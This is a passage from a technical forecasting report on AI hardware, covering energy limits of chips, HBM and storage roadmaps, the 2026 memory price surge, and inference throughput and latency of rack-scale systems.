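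AMD's MI300X of 2023 is already within the predicted range for the ceiling, with a listed speed of 163 trillion 32-bit operations a second. It is built from stacked pieces of silicon, which the model did not allow for. NVIDIA's data-center chips have fallen behind the model's trend. At the model's doubling time of 2.7 years, a 2024 successor to the H100 should have reached about 110 trillion operations a second, but the B200 reaches about 80 trillion.

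NVIDIA put its transistors into tensor cores by choice, not because it had run into a limit. The model excludes tensor cores, but they already take the H100 to the top of the predicted range for 16-bit arithmetic. The predicted ceiling may therefore be right for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic but matter very little for AI.

A deeper problem is that the model uses process size as a stand-in for transistors' smallest real dimension, because Epoch AI found that the two had tracked each other closely in the past. On imec's roadmap, node names pass 0.7 nm in 2033 and continue to 0.2 nm, while gates stay about 40 nm apart. These names are marketing labels, so a limit based on the size of an atom can't be used to predict when they will end. The model is better evidence for the general claim that simple shrinking runs out in the early 2030s, which both roadmaps support, than for any particular speed.

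### Energy per operation

Energy is a firmer limit than size, because every operation produces heat and uses electricity, which costs money. The H100 does about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, so each one takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules.

Physics sets a minimum for conventional computing. Landauer's principle holds that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

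Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, roughly 240 million times less than the H100 uses for one operation. Chips can close little of that gap. A transistor working near the minimum would flip at random, so reliable switching needs 10 to 100 times more energy, and one operation takes many switches. Charging the wires between transistors also takes energy.

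Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the practical limit by adding the two main costs of one 4-bit operation:

energy = (energy per switch × switches) + (wire capacitance per meter × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

Each term in the estimate is a range instead of a single value. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them switch at any moment, so the low end is 30 switches. The high end is 3,000, to allow for control circuits. Each switch uses between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. Average wire length runs from 12.5 to 190 nm, and voltage from 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today. In the middle of these ranges, switches and wires use about the same energy.

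Drawing values at random from the ranges gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the H100, Ho and colleagues divide by 16, because a multiplier for numbers four times as long needs about 16 times the circuitry. That leaves room for a 207-fold improvement over the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of 5, so the possible improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

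To convert this into years, we need a rate of improvement. Ho and colleagues report that the 32-bit efficiency of GPUs doubled every 2.7 years over the previous 15 years. The recent pace is similar, since performance per watt almost tripled in the four years from the A100 to the B200.

doublings available = log₂ 207 = 7.7

years available = 7.7 × 2.7 = 21

Counting from the H100's release in 2022, conventional chips would reach the energy limit in about 2043, or between 2037 and 2049 within one standard deviation. The B200 is 1.6 times as energy-efficient as the H100, which leaves a further factor of about 130 before the limit. On these figures, there is about a one-in-six chance that conventional chips reach the limit by 2037 and almost no chance that they reach it by 2030.

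Industry projections leave less room for improvement. According to Ho and colleagues, the 2022 IEEE roadmap projects no fall in wire capacitance for 15 years, and a supply voltage of 0.6 volts and a gate pitch of 38 nm in 2037. That gate pitch implies wires about 190 nm long. With those values and 300 wires per operation, the paper's formula gives only an 11-fold improvement in efficiency over the H100, enough to sustain the present pace until about 2031. With 30 wires, the theoretical minimum, it gives about 110-fold, enough to last until 2040. So if voltages and wires improve no faster than the roadmap projects, efficiency can keep improving at its present pace through the 2030s only if designers remove nearly all of the overhead around each multiplication.

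Energy also limits price-performance. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. Suppose hardware cost per operation falls 410-fold over the next fifteen years, while energy efficiency doubles every 2.7 years and so improves about 47-fold. Electricity would then cost nearly as much as the chips, and the combined cost per operation would fall only 240-fold.

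Even if chips were free, buyers would still pay for electricity, which limits how far the cost of computing can fall. If efficiency tops out at 207 times the H100's and the electricity price stays the same, the combined cost of chips and electricity can fall by a factor of at most about 2,300. With an efficiency limit five times higher, the factor is about 11,000. Conventional chips therefore can't reach the top of the random-walk range for 2040, a 19,000-fold gain, once electricity is included, and a forecaster should cut off that end of the range. The slow growth in density and efficiency is also a reason to put the median for 2040 nearer to 60-fold, the figure from the longer price series, than to 410-fold.

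### Optical, analog and reversible computing

These estimates apply only to digital chips that compute with electric charge and lose the energy as heat. A different kind of machine could raise progress above the trend, but probably not soon. Researchers built working FinFETs in the late 1990s, but Intel didn't sell chips with them until 2012, even though the change kept silicon, existing software and most of the factory. Epoch AI also notes that any rival to today's transistors has to catch up with decades of investment. If a technology that works in small demonstrations now took as long as the FinFET, it would reach the market around 2040.

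Optical processors multiply numbers by changing the intensity of light as it passes through a chip. Light loses little energy on the way, but the processor has to convert every input from electricity to light and every result back. In 2025 the American company Lightmatter published results from a processor that ran standard language and image models almost as accurately as an electronic chip. It did about 65 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per joule, which is a little over half the H100's efficiency.

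Light has better prospects for moving data. In Ho and colleagues' figures, sending one bit off a chip takes 1 to 10 trillionths of a joule, while the arithmetic for one 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 trillionths. Always Be Curious reports that imec plans optical connections inside the package from A10, around 2031. These would help large systems of chips but wouldn't change the energy needed for the arithmetic.

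Analog chips store each model parameter as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. Applying a voltage to the cell produces a current equal to voltage times conductance, and currents that meet on a shared wire add up. A grid of cells can therefore multiply a whole matrix without fetching the parameters from memory. The weaknesses are noise, which limits precision, and the circuits needed to convert the results back to digital form.

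In 2023 IBM demonstrated a speech-recognition chip of this kind with 35 million cells and up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule, more than four times the H100's peak efficiency on 8-bit numbers. By 2025 the GB300 reached almost 11 trillion operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, so digital chips had nearly caught up, and they can run models thousands of times larger. Analog designers have to compete with digital chips that keep improving, which will be easier if digital progress slows in the 2030s.

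Reversible computing has the largest theoretical potential because Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a reversible circuit never erases any. It moves charge gradually and recovers most of the energy for the next step instead of losing it as heat. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing reported that a small test chip had recovered part of its switching energy, but the chip is still far from a processor that could compete with a GPU.

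Reversible chips are also poor value at present prices. The energy lost in each step is roughly proportional to the circuit's speed, so cutting losses by 90% means running about ten times slower and using ten times as many chips for the same output. With the H100's figures, that would mean spending another $270,000 on hardware to save $2,700 of electricity. Reversible chips will make sense only if hardware becomes far cheaper relative to power.

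## Forecasting memory and data storage

According to the most detailed public projection, the speed of the memory beside AI processors could rise about 33% a year into the late 2030s, but its capacity only about 14% a year. Memory prices have recently risen rather than fallen, and the same chip cost more than five times as much in September 2026 as it had eleven months earlier.

### What AI keeps in each tier

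Fast memory is expensive, so computers use a little of it and keep most of their data in slower, cheaper tiers. The table gives approximate sizes and prices. A gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes and a terabyte (TB) is a thousand gigabytes.

| Tier | What AI keeps there | Size | Rough price per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip memory (SRAM) | Numbers in use at that moment | Tens to hundreds of megabytes per chip | $300 or more |
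| HBM | Model weights and working context | 288 GB on NVIDIA's Rubin | Heading toward $32 |
| Ordinary DRAM | Paused conversations, data in preparation | Up to a few TB per server | $15 |
| Flash | Training data in use, saved copies of models | Up to about 245 TB per drive | $0.20 to $0.45 |
| Hard disk | Raw data | 30 to 40 TB per drive | 1.5 cents before the shortage |
| Tape | Archives and backups | 30 to 40 TB per cartridge | 1 cent or less |

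Weights are the model's parameters. The working context, or key-value cache, stores intermediate results for each conversation and grows with every token. Both normally have to be in HBM.

Training text takes up little space. At about four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens come to 60 TB, which fits on a single large flash drive. A mid-training copy of a trillion-parameter model needs about 14 TB, at 14 bytes per parameter. Raw web pages and video need far more, but the scarce storage for language models is the kind at the top of the table.

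On-chip memory has little room to improve. Relative to the finest lines on the chip, an SRAM cell takes about twenty times the area of a DRAM cell, and SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. Designers can add more on-chip memory only by using more silicon.

### Why DRAM cells have nearly stopped shrinking

HBM and ordinary server memory use the same kind of cell, made of one transistor and one capacitor. The capacitor stores a bit as a charge of about 40,000 electrons. To read the bit, the chip switches on the transistor, which lets the charge flow onto a wire shared with many other cells. This weakens the signal about fivefold, and a circuit called a sense amplifier detects what is left. The charge also leaks away, so the chip must rewrite each cell as often as every 32 milliseconds.

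A narrower capacitor holds less charge unless it is also taller. Capacitors are already about 1,000 nanometers tall and only tens of nanometers wide, and holes that deep and narrow are very hard to etch straight. Sense amplifiers also become less sensitive as they shrink, just as the signals get weaker. These problems have slowed the growth of DRAM density. *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024) found that density had only doubled in a decade, or about 7% a year, compared with doubling every 18 months at its fastest. The most common chip in 2024 had been on sale for eight years and still cost about $3 per gigabyte, the same as when it was new.

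The next large increase in DRAM density could come from standing each cell's transistor upright under its capacitor. This would cut the cell's area from 6F² to 4F², where F is the width of the finest lines on the chip. In theory, 50% more cells would then fit into the same area, but Patel and colleagues expect a real gain of less than 30%. Because 4F² is the minimum for a flat grid of one-bit cells, any further increase in density would require shrinking F or building cells in layers.

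If DRAM density grew 7% a year, it would rise 1.3-fold from 2026 to 2030 and 2.6-fold by 2040. Vertical transistors could raise the 2040 figure to about 3.4-fold. Layered DRAM could increase density further, but it has no production record to extrapolate from.

### KAIST's roadmap for HBM

HBM gets around slow progress in DRAM cells by stacking DRAM chips and connecting them to the processor with thousands of short wires. In June 2025, KAIST TERALAB, the Korean university laboratory whose earlier roadmap underestimated HBM speeds, published a projection to 2038, which Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM Roadmap* describes. No manufacturer has committed to it. According to heise online's *15,000 watts*, the projection is meant to identify technical problems, not to predict release dates.

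The figures below come from 3D InCites (2025), Blocks and Files' *Four more HBM generations to arrive* and Tom's Hardware's *HBM development roadmap revealed*.

| Generation | Year | Connections × speed of each | Bandwidth per stack | Layers | Capacity per stack | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 × 8 Gb/s | 2 TB/s | 12–16 | 36–48 GB | 75 W |
| HBM5 | 2029 | 4,096 × 8 Gb/s | 4 TB/s | 16 | 80 GB | 100 W |
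| HBM6 | 2032 | 4,096 × 16 Gb/s | 8 TB/s | 16–20 | 96–120 GB | 120 W |
| HBM7 | 2035 | 8,192 × 24 Gb/s | 24 TB/s | 20–24 | 160–192 GB | 160 W |
| HBM8 | 2038 | 16,384 × 32 Gb/s | 64 TB/s | up to 24 | 200–240 GB | 180 W |

A gigabit (Gb) is an eighth of a gigabyte, so multiplying connections by speed and dividing by eight gives the bandwidth. The growth rates over twelve years are:

bandwidth: (64 ÷ 2)^(1/12) = 1.33, or 33% a year

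capacity: (240 ÷ 48)^(1/12) = 1.14, or 14% a year

The starting figures are slightly uncertain. NVIDIA lists Rubin at 19.2 TB/s across eight stacks, or 2.4 TB/s each, so HBM4 is already about a fifth faster than in the roadmap. Blocks and Files gives HBM4's maximum capacity as 64 GB instead of 48 GB, which would lower capacity growth to 12% a year.

Bandwidth is projected to grow 26% a year up to 2032 and 41% a year after that, so most of the gain comes in the years that are hardest to predict. At the earlier rate, a stack would reach 32 TB/s in 2038, half the projected figure. The relevant entry for 2030 is HBM5, with twice HBM4's bandwidth and 1.7 times its capacity.

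The capacity figures depend on DRAM cells shrinking faster than they have recently. Going from 16 layers to 24 increases capacity only 1.5 times, so each layer also has to hold 3.3 times as much, 80 gigabits instead of 24. At the recent rate of one doubling per decade, each layer would hold only 2.3 times as much, and an HBM8 stack would reach about 165 GB. Vertical transistors could make up most of the difference.

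Tall stacks are also hard to build. If each bond between layers succeeds 99% of the time, a stack with 8 bonds works 92% of the time and one with 24 bonds works 79% of the time. Height is limited too, because the stack has to be level with the processor beside it. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains that the industry raised the height limit from 720 to 775 micrometers to fit 16 layers. Fitting more layers will probably require joining them copper to copper, without solder bumps between them. KAIST expects this method to arrive with HBM6, but manufacturers have repeatedly postponed it.

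Power may be the weakest part of the projection. Bandwidth rises 32-fold while power rises only 2.4-fold, so energy per bit must fall about 13-fold in four generations. By the laboratory's figures, doubling the speed from HBM3E to HBM4 at the same capacity raised power from 32 to 43 watts, which cut energy per bit by a third. If each of the next four generations also cut it by a third, energy per bit would fall only fivefold, and an HBM8 stack at full speed would use nearly 500 watts instead of the projected 180.

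A separate Korean projection gives similar growth rates. TrendForce's *Korean Researcher Says HBM9 Could Arrive in 2040* (2025) reports that Yang Jun-mo of the Korea Nanofab Center expects bandwidth of 128 TB/s per stack by about 2040, but only four times HBM4's capacity. Multiplying Yang's number of connections by the speed of each gives 147 TB/s, so the figures are approximate. Both forecasts extend the same industry trends, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

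Chip designers can also add more stacks. KAIST imagines a module in the mid-2030s with 32 stacks and about 6 TB of memory, 21 times as much as Rubin. But the module would have eight processor chips, compared with Rubin's two, so memory per processor chip would rise only about fivefold.

### Flash, disks and archives

Manufacturers can still increase the capacity of flash memory by adding layers, without making the memory cells smaller. They deposit hundreds of alternating layers of conductor and insulator, etch deep vertical holes through them, and form a cell wherever a hole crosses a conducting layer. Wong and colleagues report that SK hynix's 321-layer flash holds 44% more data per wafer than its 238-layer predecessor.

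The number of layers in flash memory is limited by how deep a straight hole manufacturers can etch. SK hynix can manage about 120 layers at a time, so it builds its 321-layer flash as three decks, each needing its own round of etching and filling. Adding 35% more layers took 30% more process steps, so the cost per layer barely fell. Layer count alone is also a poor measure of progress, since Kioxia and SanDisk's upcoming 332-layer flash should be nearly 40% denser than SK hynix's.

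Storing more bits in each cell is harder. A cell with n bits needs 2ⁿ distinguishable voltage levels, so going from four bits to five doubles the levels from 16 to 32 but stores only 25% more data. SK hynix has built experimental cells split into two halves with six levels each. The halves give 36 combinations, enough for five bits, but Wong and colleagues doubt that the method is cost-effective yet.

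If each generation takes two years and adds 30% to 44%, flash density will roughly double by 2030 and rise 6- to 13-fold by 2040. Samsung said in 2022 that it was aiming for 1,000 layers by 2030. Its next generation has a little over 430, and two more generations with 35% more layers each would reach only about 800.

Further growth in hard disk capacity depends on heat-assisted (laser) recording. Seagate's ten-disk drives of this kind reached 36 TB in 2025. The company has also reported a laboratory disk that holds 6.9 TB, enough for a 69 TB drive, and the industry's more ambitious targets are for 100 TB drives around 2030. Reaching 69 TB by 2030 would require growth of 14% a year from 2025, and reaching 100 TB would require 23%. Growth was only 12% a year after the failed 2009 forecast, so 14% is the safer assumption. At that rate, a drive would hold about 250 TB by 2040.

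Tape has more proven room to grow than disk because its bits are still much larger. The main cartridge format's capacity grew from 18 TB in 2021 to 40 TB in 2026, about 17% a year. In 2020, IBM and Fujifilm demonstrated a recording density that would fit 580 TB in a cartridge. At the present pace, cartridges would reach that capacity in the early 2040s.

Glass and DNA could keep archives far longer than tape, but glass is slow to write and DNA is expensive. Microsoft researchers reported in 2026 that they could store 4.8 TB in a piece of glass 12 centimeters square and 2 millimeters thick, and estimated that the data would last more than 10,000 years. One laser beam wrote about 25.6 million bits a second, so filling the glass would take more than two weeks. In 2018 researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington stored 200 megabytes in DNA and retrieved individual files from it.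 A year earlier another team had paid about $7,000 to make the DNA for 2 megabytes. That was hundreds of millions of times the price of storing the same data on tape, though the price of DNA has fallen since. Neither medium is likely to matter to AI by 2030. By 2040 glass could plausibly hold archives, but it wouldn't relieve the shortage of fast memory.

### One device and the world total

Epoch AI's central estimate is that the combined memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 grew by a factor of 4.1 a year and reached 70 million TB/s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI multiplied each quarter's shipments from five chip designers by the bandwidth listed on the chips' data sheets. The total includes chips that buyers may not have installed yet, and its early growth looks especially fast because the count starts from zero in 2022.

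Higher bandwidth per chip explains only a small part of this growth. The bandwidth of NVIDIA's leading chip rose from 3.35 TB/s in 2022 to 8 TB/s in 2025, or 34% a year. Dividing the 4.1-fold annual growth by 1.34 leaves a factor of about 3 a year, most of which came from shipping more chips.

Growth of 4.1 times a year can't continue for long, because it would multiply total bandwidth by almost 1,200 between 2025 and 2030. Even if each stack became three or four times as fast, manufacturers would need to have shipped more than 300 times as many stacks. Diverting HBM from other customers wouldn't provide enough, since the four largest AI chip designers already used over 90% of the supply by value in 2025. The extra stacks would have to come from new factories or from lines that now make ordinary DRAM. A forecast of total bandwidth in 2030 should therefore start from planned production, since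 the 4.1 figure only describes the recent past.

### The shortage of 2026

The contract price of a standard 16-gigabit DRAM chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 by September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price of all DRAM reached $1.90 per gigabit, up from 20 to 30 cents before the surge, and HBM4 was heading toward $4. Third-quarter DRAM revenue was nearly $200 billion, 4.7 times as much as a year earlier, while shipments grew only about 4% from the previous quarter.

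The same happened with flash. Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, reports that flash revenue rose about 400% in a year, to five times its earlier level, on 14% more bits. The price per bit therefore rose to roughly 4.4 times its earlier level (5 / 1.14), while manufacturers were still adding layers.

Production costs can't explain these prices. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that SK hynix made a quarterly operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80%. If the margin fell to 30% with no change in costs or technology, the company's average price would drop by about 70%.

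Memory was already taking a growing share of AI chip costs. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% of component spending on AI chips at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while processors stayed at 13% or 14%. Some of the increase came from putting more memory on each chip, not from higher prices. At a 63% share, doubling the price of HBM raises a chip's component cost by 63%, though the effect on the selling price depends on how much of the increase the designer absorbs.

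TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that DRAM and flash will take 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, when total capital spending will rise 50%. Memory spending would then more than double in 2027, while spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall by about 9%. The 68% figure is probably too high, because companies that are expanding their data centers are unlikely to spend less on everything except memory.

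Nobody knows when memory prices will fall. SK hynix says the shortage could last through 2030, and its new plant in Indiana won't begin volume production of HBM until the third quarter of 2029, according to The Korea Times' *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). Samsung expects the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and to last through 2028, Chen (2026) reported in *Samsung*. Both companies were signing customers to multi-year contracts at the time, so they had a reason to stress scarcity. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes investors' worry about oversupply, and SK hynix's shares had halved from their mid-year peak by October despite record profits.

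Even forecasts for the next few months are unstable. In early November, TrendForce expected DRAM prices to rise faster at the start of 2027. Less than two weeks later, EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reported that TrendForce expected price growth to slow. The later forecast compounds to a price increase of 8% to 31% over 2027.

The price of DRAM in 2030 therefore depends more on the state of the market than on the technology. It could be $2 per gigabit if the shortage continues or 25 cents after a glut, an eightfold difference, while four years of density gains would cut it by a factor of only 1.3. Booms and gluts should matter less to a forecast for 2040. If costs fell only as fast as density rose, a pre-shortage price of 25 cents in 2025 would fall to about 9 cents in 2040, before inflation. Patel, Koch and Tanj put the past decade's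 price decline at about tenfold, much faster than density rose, and at that rate the price would fall below 1 cent. But they also give the example of a chip that cost the same after eight years, which suggests a forecast closer to the slower rate.

### What slow capacity growth means for models

Everything a model needs at hand has to share the same HBM:

memory needed = weights + (bytes per token × context length × number of conversations)

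A model with 2 trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up 1 TB. If it has 100 layers and keeps 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token, every token of context takes about 0.4 MB, and a million-token conversation takes 410 GB, more than a Rubin chip holds. A rack of 72 Rubin chips has about 20.7 TB, enough for the model and 48 such conversations. The same number of HBM8 stacks in 2038 would hold 138 TB, enough for the model and about 330 of these conversations, or 48 that are seven times as long. This sevenfold growth over twelve years would be much slower than the growth in training compute, which has been fivefold every year.

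Memory capacity also limits model size. By a common rule of thumb, the best number of parameters for a training run grows with the square root of training compute. At the current pace, that is about 2.2 times a year, or 25 times in four years. Capacity per stack rises only 1.7-fold in that time on KAIST's roadmap, so developers who followed the rule would need about 15 times as many stacks for each running copy of the model. Many already train smaller models on more data, partly because these are cheaper to serve, and slow growth in memory capacity gives them another reason to do so.

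Developers have used up spare memory quickly in the past. Patel and colleagues observe that they expand models and contexts to fill each new generation of HBM, and relax their memory-saving techniques until they run out again. Those techniques could still save a lot of memory. Storing the context at 4 bits per number instead of 16 would fit four times as many tokens, though that gain can be made only once, and newer model designs store fewer numbers per token. If ordinary contexts reach tens of millions of tokens by 2030, better compression will probably have contributed more than larger memory chips.

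Cheaper kinds of memory and storage can also help. At 2026 prices, holding the 410 GB conversation takes about $13,000 of HBM, $6,000 of ordinary DRAM or $100 to $200 of flash. An operator can move it to flash while the user is away, but a fast drive reading 14 GB a second takes about half a minute to load it back.

High-bandwidth flash, a proposed product that stacks flash chips the way HBM stacks DRAM, would shorten that wait. In one KAIST design for HBM8, the flash holds 1,024 GB next to 240 GB of HBM. But common flash cells wear out after roughly 1,000 to 3,000 rewrites, so flash suits weights, which seldom change, better than working context, which changes constantly. Overwriting the flash once an hour would wear it out in six weeks to four months.

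## Forecasting processing speed

The speed of an AI system can mean the operations its chips perform each second, the tokens it produces each second for all its users, or the time one user has to wait. The arithmetic speed of leading AI supercomputers has risen about 2.5-fold a year, while the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using tools) recently rose 4.6-fold in a year. There is no well-documented trend in how fast an ordinary user receives text. Forecasters can therefore project total output to 2030 with some confidence, but they have much less evidence for projecting waiting time, which also limits how large a training run can be.

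In tests, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system produced more total output when it served more requests at once, but each user received tokens more slowly. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that the system produced about 48,900 tokens a second when it served 1,536 requests at once. Each user received 32 tokens a second, and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token. With five requests at once, each user received 161 tokens a second, but total output fell to 804 tokens a second.

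### A rack serving a trillion-parameter model

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model that uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. The rack can do 720 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 4-bit numbers and move 576 TB a second between memory and processors. In the basic example, each user sends an 8,000-token prompt and gets a 1,000-token answer.

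As in the earlier TPU example, each stage of the job takes as long as the slower of arithmetic and data movement.

Arithmetic speed limits how fast the rack can read the prompt. The rack processes all 8,000 tokens together, so it needs to fetch the parameters only once. At 4 bits each, the parameters occupy 500 GB and take 0.87 milliseconds to read, however many users there are. The arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond per user, or about 100 milliseconds for 100 users.

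Bandwidth limits how fast the rack can write the answer. Each new token depends on the one before, so the rack has to fetch the parameters again for every token. Over 1,000 tokens, fetching the parameters takes 868 milliseconds, and reading the working context adds about 0.5 milliseconds per user. The arithmetic for an answer takes at most about 0.5 milliseconds per user.

An operator can overlap the two stages, using the processors to work on the next prompts while memory supplies data for the current answers. For a batch of B users, the total time in milliseconds is then:

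batch time = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B

| Users served together | Batch time | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 1.07 s | 374,000 | 935 |
| 869 | 1.30 s | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 s | 667,000 | 333 |

Batching lets each reading of the parameters serve more users, but beyond about 870 users the processors are fully occupied, and adding more only slows everyone down. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the rack reaches that point at 130 users.

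Speculative decoding also gets more tokens from each reading. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, so each correct guess saves a pass. Epoch AI estimates that good versions triple writing speed when bandwidth is the bottleneck. The gain for the whole job is 1.6- to 2-fold, because speculative decoding doesn't speed up prompt processing. Checking guesses also takes more arithmetic per byte, so it takes fewer users to use up the rack's spare processor time.

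Real racks are slower than this. Epoch AI adjusted the model to match 111 test runs from SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design. In the best fit, processors reached 65% of their rated speed and memory reached 30%, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds at each step. These adjustments cut the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. The largest runs used far fewer than 72 chips, so the figure for a full rack is partly an extrapolation.

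### What longer contexts do to total output

By the end of 2025, NVIDIA had sold about 48,000 racks' worth of GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI arithmetic capacity. Epoch AI estimates that if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, they could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts and 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. In these estimates, making prompts 16 times longer cuts output by a factor of 40.

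Most of the drop comes from processing longer prompts. The racks process about 180 billion tokens a second, prompts and answers combined, in the short case and 65 billion in the long one, a fall of less than threefold. The rest of the drop comes from attention, the part of the model that compares each token with all the earlier ones, because its arithmetic grows with the square of the prompt's length.

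This could cancel several years of hardware growth. Epoch AI expects output for a fixed model and prompt length to grow 3.4-fold a year. If the typical request grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, the loss would cancel three years of that growth (3.4³ = 39). Contexts are already getting longer. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) write in *AgentX* that long agent sessions now dominate the traffic on commercial AI services. In a set of such sessions that NVIDIA (2026) describes, the median context grew from about 30,000 tokens at the model's first response to about 200,000 by its 300th.

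The 500 million figure is probably too low for a well-run agent service, because Epoch AI treats every request as new. An agent resends nearly the same text at each turn, so the operator can store the working context instead of recomputing it. Nexithon Technologies describes an eight-hour test in which the companies WEKA and Nebius ran 512 coding sessions on one eight-chip server. Adding flash storage for old context raised output per chip 3.7-fold over using HBM alone. The share of successful requests that got a first token within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%.

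### The Inference Performance Index

FLOP/s leaves out memory and the links between chips, so it is a poor measure of how much work a chip can do for agents. Epoch AI's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for both and expresses each chip's performance as an equivalent number of GB300s. Nexithon Technologies reports that on agentic work a GB300 scores about 25 times as high as an H100 on the index, although the GB300's 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. A GB300 in a 72-chip rack scores about 1.9 times as high as a B300, which uses the same silicon in groups of eight.

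Memory capacity helps explain the large gap. Eight H100s have 640 GB, and Kimi K2.6's parameters take up 500 GB of that. The remaining 140 GB holds about 31 conversations of 128,000 tokens, or 4 per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20.7 TB and needs only one copy of the parameters, so it has room for about 4,500 such conversations, or 63 per chip. The rack can therefore serve many more people each time it reads the parameters.

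Other tests support the index's general finding. On AA-AgentPerf, an agent test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the GB300 scored 20 times as high as the H100's generation, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* (2026). The H200 differs from the H100 only in its memory, so comparing the two better isolates the effect of memory. The H200 runs a 70-billion-parameter model up to 1.9 times as fast as the H100, according to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*.

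The advantage is smaller per dollar and varies with the job. IFP, a Washington think tank, adjusted for price and found Blackwell chips about equal to the H200 on many inference jobs, up to 5 times better on the jobs that suit them best, and 1.5 times better in training. A SemiWiki summary of SemiAnalysis's tests puts Blackwell's advantage much higher, with 10 to 65 times the output per dollar of the H100's generation, depending on how fast each user needs the text. The 25-fold figure therefore applies to large models with long contexts and shouldn't go into a general forecast of AI computing.

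Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with chip sales. Capacity for agentic work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. A forecast of agent capacity based on FLOP/s alone would have been too low by a factor of 1.8 after one year. If both growth rates continued, the forecast would be too low by a factor of about 10 after four years.

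The gap probably won't last that long, because much of it comes from replacing one kind of machine with another. Per FLOP/s, a GB300 is about ten times as good for agents as an H100. Once most of the world's chips sit in large racks with plenty of memory, owners can't repeat that gain. A forecaster can reasonably expect a few-fold gain beyond the FLOP/s trend by 2030, but shouldn't assume that 4.6 a year will keep compounding.

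Vera Rubin may extend the bonus by one more generation. *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) reports that it was 95% faster than the GB300 in the standard MLPerf inference tests, and *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that it was up to twice as fast in training. On MLPerf's new agent test, however, NVIDIA reports more than ten times the output per kilowatt in provisional results, and its own August tests had shown up to 30 times. Rubin's memory bandwidth is only 2.4 times the GB300's, so the chip alone can hardly explain the tenfold gain. The test compares systems at a minimum of 50 tokens a second per user. At that speed, the GB300 system could handle only 48 requests at once, while the Rubin system could handle 1,024. A lower minimum might well have produced a smaller ratio.

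Software also speeds up inference. HardverFokusz.hu reports that NVIDIA's software changes made its systems up to 1.6 times as fast between two rounds of the benchmark. A forecaster who includes such gains in inference capacity should leave them out of the estimate for algorithms to avoid counting them twice.

### How long one user waits

A faster processor barely shortens one user's wait, and the adjusted rack model suggests that faster memory now helps less than expected. At 30% of its rated speed, the memory takes 2.9 milliseconds to deliver Kimi K2.6's parameters. The fixed delay of 5 milliseconds brings each step to 7.9 milliseconds, or about 127 steps a second. Doubling the bandwidth would raise this to only about 155 steps a second, and infinite bandwidth to 200. Speculative decoding can produce about three tokens per step, which would give roughly 380, 470 and 600 tokens a second.

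Signal travel accounts for very little of that delay. Light in a glass fiber covers about 20 centimeters in a billionth of a second, so a signal crosses a two-meter rack in 10 billionths of a second. Synchronization takes much longer, because the chips share the work of each layer of the model and have to exchange results before any of them can start on the next. If a model has 60 layers and needs two exchanges in each, a 5-millisecond delay comes to about 40 millionths of a second per exchange, some 4,000 times the signal's travel time. The rest of each exchange is spent starting each piece of work, passing data through switches and waiting for the slowest chip.

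Engineers can reduce these delays, but they can no longer rely on rising clock speeds to do so. Distance matters more when a job spans several sites. A signal takes 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers of fiber, which equals the total fixed delay in the rack.

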